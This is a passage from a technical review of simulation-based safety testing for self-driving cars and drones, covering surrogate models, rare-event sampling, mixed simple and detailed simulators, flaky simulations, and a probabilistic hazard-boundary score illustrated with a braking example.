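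A more recent surrogate predicts how close a drone will come to an obstacle. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, placed two boxes near a drone's route and described each with five numbers for its size, position and rotation. They simulated 2,716 random arrangements along one straight reference route and trained a small neural network on the results. To test a different mission, their program shifts and rotates one leg of the new route to line up with the reference route, so the same network can predict clearance there. The program generates random arrangements and keeps those with the smallest predicted clearance. It then swaps in others whose predicted clearance is below 1.5 m to make the collection more varied, and simulates only the final collection.

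Of 900 simulations chosen in this way, 375 (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle, compared with only 10% of the random arrangements in the training data. But training and testing together took 3,616 simulations, and the same number of random tests would have produced about 350 close approaches at that 10% rate. The surrogate was therefore only slightly more efficient than random testing over the three missions that Shrinah and colleagues tested. It would save more simulations on each further mission, because the network needs no new data.

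The network's predictions also get worse when it is reused on other missions. The typical error was 0.50 m on held-out arrangements along the reference route, but 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 m on the three test missions. The largest error is almost equal to the 1.5 m clearance that the network is supposed to detect. Shrinah and colleagues point out that the drone crosses the obstacle area two or three times in the two missions with the largest errors, but only once on the reference route. Selecting the lowest predictions may add to the error, since it tends to favor cases where the predictions are too low.

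Testers can guard against such errors by simulating whenever a prediction is doubtful. Under a rule by Jodat and colleagues, which Sorokin and colleagues used as a baseline, each prediction has an error margin, and the program skips the simulation only if every value within that margin lies on the same side of the limit. With a limit of 1.5 m and a margin of 1 m, a predicted gap of 4 m counts as safe without a simulation, but a predicted gap of 2 m must be simulated because the actual gap could be as small as 1 m. ARIsTEO, a tool by Menghi and colleagues, runs the original simulation to check every failure the surrogate predicts, and improves the surrogate after each false alarm. It doesn't check cases that the surrogate predicts to be safe, so it can miss failures among them.

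These rules save simulations mainly far from the boundary. Close to it, nearly every error margin spans the limit, so the program has to simulate anyway. A surrogate can therefore help a search get near the hazard boundary quickly, but it saves few simulations on the cases that matter most. Training the surrogate is another obstacle. The drone's 2,716 training runs are more than twice the number Sharifi and colleagues allowed for an entire search, and they covered a space of ten numbers instead of 29.

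### Rare-event sampling

Rare-event sampling estimates how often a system fails when failures are too infrequent to count in ordinary random runs. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, assume that the tester knows the distribution P₀ of everyday conditions. A function m(x) gives the safety margin of a run under conditions x, with higher values being safer, and a run fails if the margin is at most γ. The quantity they want is

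p = P₀(m(X) ≤ γ).

The idea is to break one tiny probability into several moderate ones. Suppose the gap to the car in front falls below 1.5 m in one drive in a million. It might fall below 20 m in one drive in ten, below 12 m in a tenth of those, and so on down to 1.5 m at the sixth threshold. Multiplying the six factors of one tenth gives one in a million. Each factor is easy to estimate, provided the program can produce enough drives that have reached the previous threshold.

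Neural Bridge Sampling replaces these sharp levels with gradual weights. At stage k, it draws conditions with a probability proportional to

P₀(x) × exp(−β_k × max(m(x) − γ, 0)).

Conditions that lead to failure keep their full weight, and safer ones lose more weight the larger their margin. The number β_k starts at zero, where the formula gives everyday conditions, and rises from stage to stage until failures dominate. Each stage works as follows:

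1. The program uses the margins of the current runs to choose the next β, so that the total weight shrinks by a moderate factor.
2. It copies the more dangerous runs and drops the safer ones.
3. It moves each copy through a series of small changes. These tend to go against the gradient of the margin, which is the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest, while also favouring conditions that are likely under P₀.
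4. It trains a neural network to warp the new set of conditions towards a standard bell-shaped distribution. Successive stages then overlap more, and the program can estimate the ratio between their total weights more accurately.

The program stops when a large enough share of the runs fail. It then multiplies the ratios from all stages and corrects the product for the runs in the last stage that did not fail.

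Plain random sampling needs about 1/(p × e²) runs to estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of e. For a failure probability of one in a million and an error of 10%, this is 100 million runs. The number of runs Neural Bridge Sampling needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of p, so its advantage increases as failures become rarer. Sinha and colleagues used between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator runs per estimate. In one test, a rocket landed in gusts of wind described by 100 numbers, and it missed the landing pad about once in 43,000 attempts. The typical error of the estimate was 10%, compared with 105% for plain sampling with the same number of runs.

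The method can also reveal differences between controllers with similar average performance. Sinha and colleagues compared two trained controllers for a simulated racing car, with average scores of 903 and 899. One controller had very low scores more than twice as often as the other. Neural Bridge Sampling could distinguish the two at the lowest scores, where plain sampling could not.

On a full driving simulator that takes five minutes per run, 50,000 to 100,000 runs would still take between half a year and a year if done one after another. The method also needs gradients, which many simulators do not supply. The racing simulator did not, because its rendering software interrupted the calculation, so Sinha and colleagues had to train a surrogate model to obtain them. Errors in a surrogate model can slow the sampling by steering it in poor directions.

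Neural Bridge Sampling returns a probability of failure, which can be the same for very different boundaries. A car that fails only at high speed and a car that fails only in fog may both fail once in 100,000 drives. The failures that the program collects give some indication of where the boundary lies. For the rocket, they showed that gusts at high and medium altitude caused most of the misses. But the program concentrates on the most likely failures, so it may never sample parts of the boundary that are improbable under P₀. If P₀ is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and Sinha and colleagues warn that this could lead to overconfidence.

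A boundary that should hold for any component must also cover future detectors, and nobody can state how probable their outputs are. An error model like the one by Piazzoni and colleagues could supply such probabilities, but only for the detector it imitates. Finding the boundary also doesn't depend on finding rare failures. Sharifi and colleagues look for places where about one in ten neighbouring cases is unsafe, and in a synthetic test by Sinha and colleagues, plain sampling was more efficient whenever failures were more common than about one in a thousand.

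### Faster simulators

Developers can also reduce the computing time each run takes. A batched simulator runs hundreds or thousands of drives at once on one graphics processor. It is usually fast because it represents road users as simple shapes on a map and leaves out camera images.

The missing images matter less for a hazard-boundary search than for most tests, because the search itself supplies the detector's boxes. The search could run without images and render them afterwards for the few cases that a safety monitor needs to store. This works only if no other part of the car, such as a traffic-light detector, uses the camera. The driving software must also run fast enough to keep up with the simulator, since a thousand simulated cars need a thousand copies of the planner.

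A learned simulator is a neural network, trained on recorded drives, that generates the next scene or camera image from the previous scenes and the car's commands. It can reproduce the look of real streets without anyone modelling them by hand. However, recordings contain very few near-crashes, so the network has the least data about the situations closest to the boundary. Its errors can also build up over a run, because each new scene depends on scenes the network has already generated.

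A tester can also run an existing simulator at a coarser setting. MFBO-Drive (2026), which Sorokin and colleagues mention, chooses both the next scenario and its level of detail, for example by lowering the frame rate. Fewer steps take less time, but the simulator can miss a violation that occurs between them. Sorokin and colleagues ran CARLA in steps of 0.15 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 3 m in that time, twice the 1.5 m gap that Sharifi and colleagues require.

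### How a cheaper simulator moves the boundary

The braking example shows how a harmless-looking simplification can shift the boundary. In that example, the brakes reach full force immediately. Suppose a more detailed simulator includes a lag of 0.2 seconds before they take effect. The car travels on at full speed during the lag, so

longest safe delay = (38.5 − v²/12) / v − 0.2.

At 15 m/s, the longest safe delay falls from 1.3 seconds in the simple simulator to 1.1 seconds in the detailed one. At 20 m/s it falls from 0.26 to 0.06 seconds, so a detector that is a tenth of a second late is safe only in the simple simulator. The speed above which even an instant report comes too late drops from 21.5 to 20.3 m/s.

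The two simulators give different results only for cases between their two curves, so they can match on most cases and still place the boundary differently. If a tester at 15 m/s picked delays at random between zero and three seconds, the simulators would give the same result about 93% of the time. The other 7% or so would lie in a narrow strip along the boundary, which is where a boundary search concentrates its tests.

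### SimFusion

SimFusion uses both a simple and a detailed simulator and selects which one to run for each test. It predicts only whether the two would give the same verdict. Sorokin and colleagues consider this much easier to learn than predicting how the car will behave, as a surrogate must.

Before the search, 592 scenarios were run in both a simple and a detailed simulator and labelled by whether the two results agreed. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability of agreement from the numbers that describe a scenario. During the search, an evolutionary program generates new scenarios by combining and altering the most dangerous ones so far. A scenario goes to the simple simulator if its estimated probability of agreement exceeds 0.8, and to the detailed one otherwise. Results from both simulators guide the next round of the search.

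The experiments covered Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, each with a simple and a detailed simulator, and ran more than 27,000 executions in about 480 hours. Sorokin and colleagues gave every method the same time and used the detailed simulator to check every failure the methods found. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per search.

| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
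|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Vehicle cutting in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. The ratio to the detailed simulator ranged from 1.4 when a vehicle cut in to 3.2 when a pedestrian crossed. In the FrenetiX scenario, a run also counted as a failure if the car ended more than 2 m from its goal, which is not necessarily a hazard.

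SimFusion used 3,085 detailed runs, 31% fewer than the 4,500 used by the detailed-only search. Its total excludes the runs that produced the classifier's training data. Including the 592 detailed ones would reduce the saving to about 18%, although later searches could reuse the classifier. For Autoware Mini, collecting the training data took 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six searches raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the surrogate's 99 seconds.

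Speed explains little of the increase in failures found. In the same time, SimFusion ran 278 tests on average, compared with 250 for the detailed-only search, but 52% of its tests were confirmed failures, compared with 27%. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, because SimFusion found 17% more failures on Autoware Mini, and 22% more on FrenetiX, than a version that picked the simulator at random. But on Autoware Mini, the random version must still have found roughly 1.8 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from mixing two simulators. Why mixing helps so much remains unclear.

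The two kinds of simulator agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on safe runs, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. Sorokin and colleagues state that the simple simulators missed real failures more often than they produced false ones. However, their reported precision and recall imply the opposite, and match the agreement rates only if the two driving systems are swapped. Whichever version is correct, the simple simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed ones.

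Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the scenarios that SimFusion had run only in the simple simulator and that had passed there, and reran them in the detailed simulator. In the pedestrian scenario 20% of them failed, and in the FrenetiX scenario 16%. This is the most worrying result for a hazard boundary, because a developer mapping the boundary would record these cases as safe, and a safety monitor built on the map would give no warning when they occurred. Missing a few failures matters little to a developer who only wants to find failures, if the search finds twice as many overall. Running every case near the boundary in the detailed simulator would prevent the mapping errors, but would also give up much of the saving.

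### Disagreement between simulators and the gap to reality

SimFusion treats the detailed simulator's result as the truth, but detailed simulators can give different results too. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping network on the same 70 m road with three bends in three widely used simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Verdicts can also change when the same simulator repeats a run, but the researchers found little such variation on their trial roads.

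They then searched for roads that would cause a failure in all three simulators. When the search used one simulator, 47% of the failures it found recurred in all three. When it ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads that were dangerous in both, the share rose to 70%. The share depended heavily on which two simulators were paired, and also on the network being tested. BeamNG and Donkey together reached 99% for one lane-keeping network but only 25% for another. The whole study took about 1,395 hours of computing.

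To save time, they also trained a classifier to predict the roads on which the simulators would disagree, and skipped those roads. SimFusion instead sends such cases to the detailed simulator. Skipping these cases makes sense for a developer who wants only failures on which the simulators agree. It would be a mistake in a boundary search, because simulators with slightly different boundaries disagree about exactly the cases that lie between those boundaries.

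If a case produces a failure in one simulator but not in another, at least one of them is wrong about the real car. Both can also be wrong when their results match, for example if they assume the same incorrect grip on a wet road. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be real if only that simulator includes the effect that causes it. Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared two general-purpose simulators with a digital twin, a simulation of one particular vehicle. The two together predicted the twin's failures better than either did alone, but because the twin is also a simulation, this doesn't show how well they predict the real car's failures.

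Tests on real roads can't easily locate the boundary, since a test just beyond it may end in a crash. Some of the quantities that determine the boundary are easier to measure. A test on an empty track can measure the brake lag, which in the braking example would be enough to correct the whole curve. A real car has a planner that reacts to every box, so a few measurements will not completely correct its boundary.

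Unrealistic images do little harm during Sharifi and colleagues' search, but they become a problem in operation, when a safety monitor has to compare real camera images with the rendered ones stored during the search.

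## Why the same region gives both safe and unsafe outcomes

A driving simulator can give different outcomes for two nearly identical cases, and sometimes for the same case run twice. Such a simulation is flaky, a term software engineers use for a test that passes on some runs and fails on others although neither the test nor the software has changed. As a result, safe and unsafe outcomes near the hazard boundary overlap in a band instead of meeting at a line.

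The braking example needs only one change to produce such a band. Until now the car always braked at 6 m/s². Suppose that its deceleration instead varies from run to run and is equally likely to take any value between 5 and 7 m/s². Braking from 15 m/s at a deceleration of a takes 112.5/a metres, so the car stops too close to the obstacle whenever a is below

a_min = 112.5 / (38.5 − 15 × delay).

The probability of a violation is the part of the range from 5 to 7 that lies below this value, or (a_min − 5)/2.

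| Delay | Deceleration needed | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 4.8 m/s² | 0% |
| 1.1 s | 5.1 m/s² | 6% |
| 1.2 s | 5.5 m/s² | 24% |
| 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 46% |
| 1.4 s | 6.4 m/s² | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 7.0 m/s² | 100% |

Delays between about 1.07 and 1.50 seconds can lead to either safe or unsafe outcomes. The probability of a violation passes 10% near 1.12 seconds and 50% near 1.32 seconds, which was the limit when the car always braked at 6 m/s². A developer who kept the old limit would accept a violation in half of the runs at that delay. To reduce the probability to 10%, the detector would have to report the obstacle about 0.2 seconds earlier.

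### Four sources of variation

Some of the variation is deliberate. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) distinguishes intentional nondeterminism, which developers program into a simulator, from unintentional nondeterminism. Developers add randomness when they cannot predict how something, such as a pedestrian, will behave. In the CARLA simulator, for example, pedestrians can walk along randomly chosen routes. A program makes such choices with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. With a fixed seed, the pedestrians should take the same routes in every run.

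Fixing the seed does not remove unintended variation, much of which comes from the game engine. CARLA runs on the Unreal Engine, which was built for video games, where speed matters more than repeatability. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains how such an engine can produce different results from identical inputs. Games often set the length of each physics step by how long the computer took to draw the previous frame, so a busy computer takes fewer and longer steps.

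Testers can fix the step, but the engine still divides its work among several threads, and the operating system decides which thread runs first. The order matters because computers round decimal numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues stress that rounding alone would produce the same error every time, so the result changes between runs only if the order of the operations also changes.

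A case can also leave out something that affects the outcome. The 29 numbers that Sharifi and colleagues use include the density of pedestrians but not each pedestrian's position. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA does not record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually placed in the scene. Two runs with the same 29 numbers can therefore have different traffic, and the tester may be unable to tell from the records. In the braking example, the missing number is the deceleration, and adding it would make the boundary sharp again. But each added number enlarges the search space, and nobody can list every relevant detail of a street.

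Neural networks can turn a tiny difference in their input into a large difference in their output. An object detector typically reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, so a change of a few pixels can decide whether a distant pedestrian appears in the output. This can happen even if the network always gives the same answer to the same image, because it may give a different answer to another image that no person could tell apart from the first. In the search by Sharifi and colleagues, the program supplies the detector's outputs, so the detector is not a source of variation, but any other trained part of the car can still amplify small differences in its input.

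### How far the engine alone moves a car

Chance and colleagues measured the engine's contribution without any driving software. Cars and pedestrians in CARLA followed fixed routes at a T-junction, and each of six tests ran 1,000 times. The researchers kept the physics step constant and ran the simulator in synchronous mode, in which it waits for the controlling program before every step. They logged all positions every 0.1 seconds and calculated how much each varied across the repeats. They also kept the computer busy with other work, up to 95% of its capacity.

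The table shows the largest standard deviation of any position at any moment. The last column leaves out runs with more than 75% load and everything that happened after a collision.

| Test | All runs | Restricted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars, collision | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, collision | 59 cm | under 0.001 cm |
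| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | under 0.001 cm | under 0.001 cm |

Collisions caused the largest deviations. In one test, a car that was not involved in the collision began to deviate about five seconds later. A boundary search avoids this effect if it stops each run at the first violation, before any collision.

The remaining difference of a few centimetres would hardly blur the limit in the braking example. A car at 15 m/s covers 7 cm in about 5 milliseconds, while the uncertain deceleration creates a band 430 milliseconds wide. The cars in these tests followed their routes regardless of what happened around them, but driving software reacts to its surroundings. A car that arrives at a junction 7 cm further along may therefore go first instead of waiting.

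Large deviations can also be rare. In preliminary trials with the Unreal Engine, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, and the other three deviated by more than 10 cm. At that rate, a tester has a 97% chance of seeing no large deviation in ten runs of the same test, and a 74% chance in 100 runs.

### How often a complete car gets two verdicts

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran randomly generated tests of complete driving systems ten times each. They used 1,000 tests for each of four combinations of simulator and driving software, and 100 for a fifth combination that was slow to run. They used synchronous mode and fixed the seeds and other settings wherever the simulators allowed it. A car failed the distance requirement if it came within 0.5 m of another vehicle, and the lane requirement if it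 strayed more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane without changing lanes. The table shows how many tests both passed and failed within their ten runs.

| Driving software | Simulator | Lane keeping | Distance to other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylot | CARLA | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Transfuser, an end-to-end network | CARLA | 40% | 4% |
| CARLA's own autopilot | CARLA | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| BeamNG's own autopilot | BeamNG | 66.9% | 74.4% |
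| BeamNG's own autopilot, empty one-lane road | BeamNG | 0.9% | not tested |

Amini and colleagues conclude that a car built from separate components, such as Pylot, is less flaky than one driven by a single end-to-end network, such as Transfuser. Their explanation is that the simulator gives the car slightly different images in each run, and a single network can pass these differences straight into the steering, while Pylot's conventional controller can correct some of them. The lane-keeping results fit this explanation, but the results for minimum distance do not. The distance verdict changed between runs in 4% of Transfuser's 100 tests and 6.4% of Pylot's 1,000, so the experiment gives no reason to expect an end-to-end network to be flakier on that requirement.

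Pylot's 6.4% is the most relevant figure for the hazard boundary because Sharifi and colleagues used the same software and simulator. It probably understates the problem for a boundary search, since most random tests are far from the boundary and pass every time.

Another comparison by Amini and colleagues suggests that cases near the limit are very unstable. When they ran random Pylot tests once each, 19 violated the distance requirement. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, 66 did. These 66 probably include the 64 tests whose verdict changed, in which case only two tests failed every time. The ratio of 19 to 66 implies that a Pylot test that can fail does so in roughly three runs out of ten.

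To check whether the changes were just glitches, two of the researchers watched recordings of the ten runs for each of 40 flaky tests, half with Pylot and half with CARLA's autopilot. Only one test showed something physically impossible, when the streets vanished from under the car. The most common difference with Pylot was that the car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others, though each run looked like normal driving.

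### The figure of one in three

In a 2025 study, Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of CARLA scenarios are potentially flaky. They cut a standard set of 25 CARLA routes into 128 shorter scenarios and ran each one ten times with TransFuser++, a successor of Transfuser. In 40 of them (31%), the car's record of violations differed between runs. In one scenario, the self-driving car met a red car at a four-way stop. It passed safely in some runs and collided in others. Sometimes the two cars blocked each other, and in at least one run the self-driving car tried to force its way out and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

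The researchers counted a scenario as flaky if the number of any type of violation changed between runs, so the figure can include scenarios whose verdict never changes. For example, a scenario counts as flaky if the car hits one vehicle in some runs and two in others, even though it fails every time. The most variable scenario was also the result of a software fault. The car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions.

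The same researchers repeated the experiment with a newer version of CARLA in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, and 96 of 220 scenarios (44%) varied. Each of the new scenarios contained a dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, so the increase does not show that CARLA had become worse. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator without pedestrians or cyclists, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, though the driving software was also different.

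Osikowicz and colleagues compared the sensor readings and driving commands from repeated runs step by step to find where the variation began. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the first difference appeared within the first three sets of sensor readings, so the simulator was starting runs from slightly different states. This is encouraging, because a fault at the start is easier to repair than one spread throughout the engine.

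Their other result for CARLA is less drastic than it sounds. The similarity between two runs fell below 10% after 12 seconds, but they calculate it by multiplying the similarities of all readings and commands up to that point. After 12 seconds there are 480 similarities to multiply, and if each were 99.5%, the product would be 9%.

### The chance that a case fails and the share of unsafe cases around it

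The probability that a case violates the requirement when the simulator runs it again is easy to confuse with the share of unsafe cases in its neighbourhood, meaning all cases within a chosen distance of it. In a perfectly repeatable simulator, that probability can only be 0% or 100%, but the share of unsafe cases nearby can take any value.

The braking example shows the difference for a delay of 1.25 seconds at 15 m/s. The neighbourhood is all delays within 0.1 seconds of that value.

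| Deceleration | Chance that the case fails | Share of violations in its neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 m/s² | 0% | 17% |
| Random between 5 and 7 m/s² | 35% | 35% |

With constant deceleration, the car stops in time in every run with a delay of 1.25 seconds, but a sixth of the neighbouring delays exceed the limit of 1.32 seconds. With random deceleration, the car fails to stop in time in about a third of the runs with a 1.25-second delay, and the average failure rate at neighbouring delays is about the same.

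Sharifi and colleagues run each case once and label it by the result, so their estimate for a neighbourhood combines both probabilities. If q is the chance that a case fails, the expected share of violations is the average of q over the neighbourhood. They use this share to score how close a case is to the boundary.

The overall failure rate doesn't show why a region gives both safe and unsafe outcomes. Suppose every case in one region fails in 10% of its runs, while in another region one case in ten always fails and the rest never do. If a tester picks cases at random from either region and runs each one once, about 10% of the runs will end in a violation. Running every case twice would distinguish the regions, because the two outcomes would differ for 18% of the cases in the first and for none in the second. Testing a smaller neighbourhood can also help. If the unsafe cases in the second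 region all lie on one side of a line, a small enough neighbourhood will usually be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, whereas in the first region 10% of runs will fail however small the neighbourhood is.

Running each case once is nevertheless the right choice if the tester wants only the share. Suppose there are M runs to spend, with r runs for each randomly chosen case. Let V be the variance of q between cases and W the average of q × (1 − q), which measures how unpredictable single runs are. The squared error of the estimated share is then, on average,

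(r × V + W) / M.

This is smallest when r is 1, because a new case provides information about the neighbourhood as well as about chance. Repeats would also greatly reduce the number of cases covered, since a search of 1,300 simulations, the number Sharifi and colleagues used, could cover only 130 cases if it ran each one ten times.

### When repeats are worth their cost

A developer who wants to repair the car needs to know whether a particular case fails reliably. The failure rate over several runs is more informative than the worst result, because the worst result depends on the number of runs. A case that fails in 10% of its runs has a 65% chance of being counted as unsafe after ten runs, and is almost certain to be after 100.

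Amini and colleagues reduced the number of repeats by training a classifier to predict from a single run whether a test's results would vary. For Pylot, it found 76% of the varying tests, and 92% of the tests it flagged did vary. A random search that used such predictions to decide when to repeat a test needed 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000. The outcomes it found were more dangerous than those from a search that ran every test once, but less dangerous than those from the search that ran every test ten times. Sorokin and colleagues describe other researchers who run a test in two simulators and treat agreement as a sign that the verdict is stable.

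Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and leaves them out of its dataset. This gives a classifier clear labels, but a boundary search that did the same would lose cases near the limit, where a small disturbance most easily changes the outcome.

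Repeated runs are also needed to find which part of a long test causes a failure. The standard technique, delta debugging, removes one piece of the test at a time and runs the rest. If the failure still occurs, the piece stays out; otherwise it goes back in. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) point out in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* that a single run can mislead this procedure. If the failure occurs in only 30% of runs, a procedure that uses one run per piece will wrongly keep an irrelevant piece 70% of the time.

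Valle and colleagues replaced the single run with repeated runs and a statistical comparison, and saved time by checking some reductions only when necessary. They tried their method on an industrial program that assigns lifts to passengers and on a mobile robot with a neural-network controller. The lift simulator was repeatable, but the assignment program used a randomized search, so the variation came from the system under test. For the robot, the variation came mainly from the simulator, image processing and communication delays.

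The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the original ones. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing events that added randomness without contributing to the failure. The figures for BeamNG fit this explanation, since its autopilot was far less flaky on an empty road than in traffic. The chance that a case fails can therefore depend on how much unrelated activity surrounds the dangerous event. Removing that activity may give a clearer result, provided that the car's reaction to it was not part of the problem.

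### Whether a deterministic simulator would restore a sharp boundary

One can object that the mixed region is only a defect of the tools. If developers fixed every seed and used a fully repeatable simulator, every case would have exactly one verdict, and a border without probabilities would separate safe cases from unsafe ones. MetaDrive comes close to full repeatability, and Chance and colleagues mention commercial simulators whose makers claim full determinism. Repeatability is useful because a developer hunting for a fault has to be able to see the same failure twice, and a comparison of two versions of the software is fairer if both face the same traffic.

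Even with a fixed seed, the position of the border depends on which seed was chosen. In the braking example, suppose the seed determines one deceleration that applies to all runs. A developer whose seed gives 6.8 m/s² will find a sharp border at 1.46 seconds, while one whose seed gives 5.2 m/s² will find it at 1.12 seconds. Both results are repeatable, but at 1.46 seconds about 90% of the other possible seeds would lead to a violation.

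The border may also be too irregular to use. A pseudo-random generator produces numbers in a fixed order, so an extra pedestrian in one scenario may use numbers that would have gone to the next road user, changing every later choice. Two neighbouring cases with the same seed can then have completely different traffic. In the braking example, the equivalent is a simulator that assigns each delay a fixed deceleration unrelated to those for nearby delays. A delay of 1.200 seconds might come with 5.2 m/s² and one of 1.201 seconds with 6.6 m/s², so the first would be unsafe and the second safe. Outcomes would switch back and forth like this throughout the band from 1.07 to 1.50 seconds. No safety monitor could measure the delay precisely enough to follow the border, but the share of unsafe cases near 1.2 seconds would still be about 24%.

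Tyres, road surfaces and other people's decisions vary in ways that the car cannot know in advance and that no random seed can fix, so a monitor has to work with probabilities even if the simulator does not. This justifies simulating only variation that resembles the variation on real roads. The order in which an operating system runs its threads is unrelated to conditions such as wet asphalt, so a band of mixed outcomes that comes from thread scheduling may be far too wide or too narrow.

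The objection is therefore right about unintended variation, which developers should remove where they can. They can use a repeatable simulator and deliberately change the seed from case to case, so that variation comes only from sources they chose. The result depends on how well they choose. If the deceleration in the braking example ranged from 4 to 7 m/s² instead of 5 to 7, the probability of a violation would pass 10% at a delay of about 0.82 seconds instead of 1.12.

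## Measuring how close a case is to a probabilistic boundary

If safe and unsafe outcomes mix, a search cannot find the hazard boundary by looking for the point where outcomes change from safe to unsafe. Sharifi and colleagues instead give each case a score from 0 to 1, called boundary fitness, where a lower score means the case is closer to the boundary. The score compares the share of unsafe cases around that case with a limit the developers have chosen.

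### From unsafe cases to unsafe regions

The developers choose a threshold probability, p_th, to classify whole regions instead of single cases. A region is "p_th-unsafe" if the share of unsafe cases in it is higher than p_th. A case picked at random from a 5%-unsafe region therefore has more than a 5% chance of a violation.

This definition does not yet fix a boundary, because the unsafe share depends on how many safe cases the region includes. In the braking example at 15 m/s, with the car always braking at 6 m/s², delays above 1.32 seconds are unsafe. The delays from 0 to 1.47 seconds form a 10%-unsafe region, since slightly more than a tenth of them exceed the limit, and that region includes a harmless delay of half a second. The range from 0 to 1.4 seconds is not a 10%-unsafe region, even though it includes a delay of 1.39 seconds, which violates the requirement every time. Sharifi and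 colleagues avoid this ambiguity by looking only at regions of one fixed size, each centred on the case they want to score, which requires a measure of distance.

### Distance between two cases

Subtracting one weather code from another would be meaningless, so Sharifi and colleagues treat the categories among the 29 numbers separately from the quantities:

distance = ½ × (share of categories that differ) + ½ × (average difference between the quantities),

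where they divide each difference by the largest value it can take. The camera image is 600 pixels high, for example, so two boxes whose top edges are 60 pixels apart differ by 0.1 in that number. The distance between two cases lies between 0 and 1. Sharifi and colleagues chose this measure because it is cheap to compute, and a search has to compute it for a great many pairs.

Categories and quantities each contribute up to half of the distance, which gives categories a lot of weight. Suppose that five of the 29 numbers are categories (the curve of the road, the time of day, the weather and the labels of the two objects) and the other 24 are quantities. A change of weather then adds 0.1 to the distance, while a quantity moving across its entire range adds only 0.021. Every change of weather counts the same, so going from clear to cloudy adds as much as going from clear to hard rain.

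Two cases that are a small distance apart can therefore differ greatly in danger. For example, two cases may be identical except that the detector reports a stopped van at the start of the run in one and near the end in the other. They are at most 0.021 apart, yet the car may brake comfortably in the first and hit the van in the second. Developers could give numbers such as the time of the report more weight, or use another distance function, which the method allows, but they would have to know beforehand which numbers matter.

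### Estimating the share of unsafe neighbours

In symbols, the neighbourhood of a case x with radius δ is

N(x, δ) = {x′ : distance(x, x′) ≤ δ}.

Nobody can simulate all of them, so the program estimates the unsafe share from the n cases in the neighbourhood that it has already run. If k of them were unsafe, the estimate is p̂ = k/n. The program reuses every stored result instead of running extra simulations, and one run can count as a neighbour of many cases. A case's score changes during the search as the program runs new cases near it.

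An estimate from few runs is unreliable, so the score also takes account of its uncertainty, using a Wilson confidence interval. This interval contains every true share p that is reasonably compatible with the observed one, meaning that

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Solving for p gives the lower limit L and the upper limit U:

L, U = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

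The simpler interval in most introductory textbooks, p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when every neighbour has the same outcome. If all ten runs are safe, it gives an unsafe share of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval gives a much more sensible range of 0 to 28%.

### The score

Boundary fitness measures how far the true share could be from the threshold, given the interval. It takes the limit that lies further away and scales the result so that it cannot exceed 1:

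fitness = max(|U − p_th|, |L − p_th|) / max(p_th, 1 − p_th).

Sharifi and colleagues use the larger difference in order to be conservative. If the score used only the estimate p̂, a single unsafe run among ten would count as a perfect match for a 10% threshold.

They illustrate the formula with a threshold of 0.05 and two cases. Around the first case, the unsafe share is 0.1 ± 0.05. The upper limit of 0.15 is 0.10 above the threshold, so the fitness is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Around the second, the share is 0.5 ± 0.1. The upper limit of 0.6 is 0.55 above the threshold, so the fitness is 0.55/0.95 = 0.579. The first case's lower fitness means it is closer to the boundary, as expected.

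The experiments used a threshold of 0.1, according to Sharifi's doctoral thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2024), which includes the same work. The table below applies the formula with that threshold to invented neighbourhoods.

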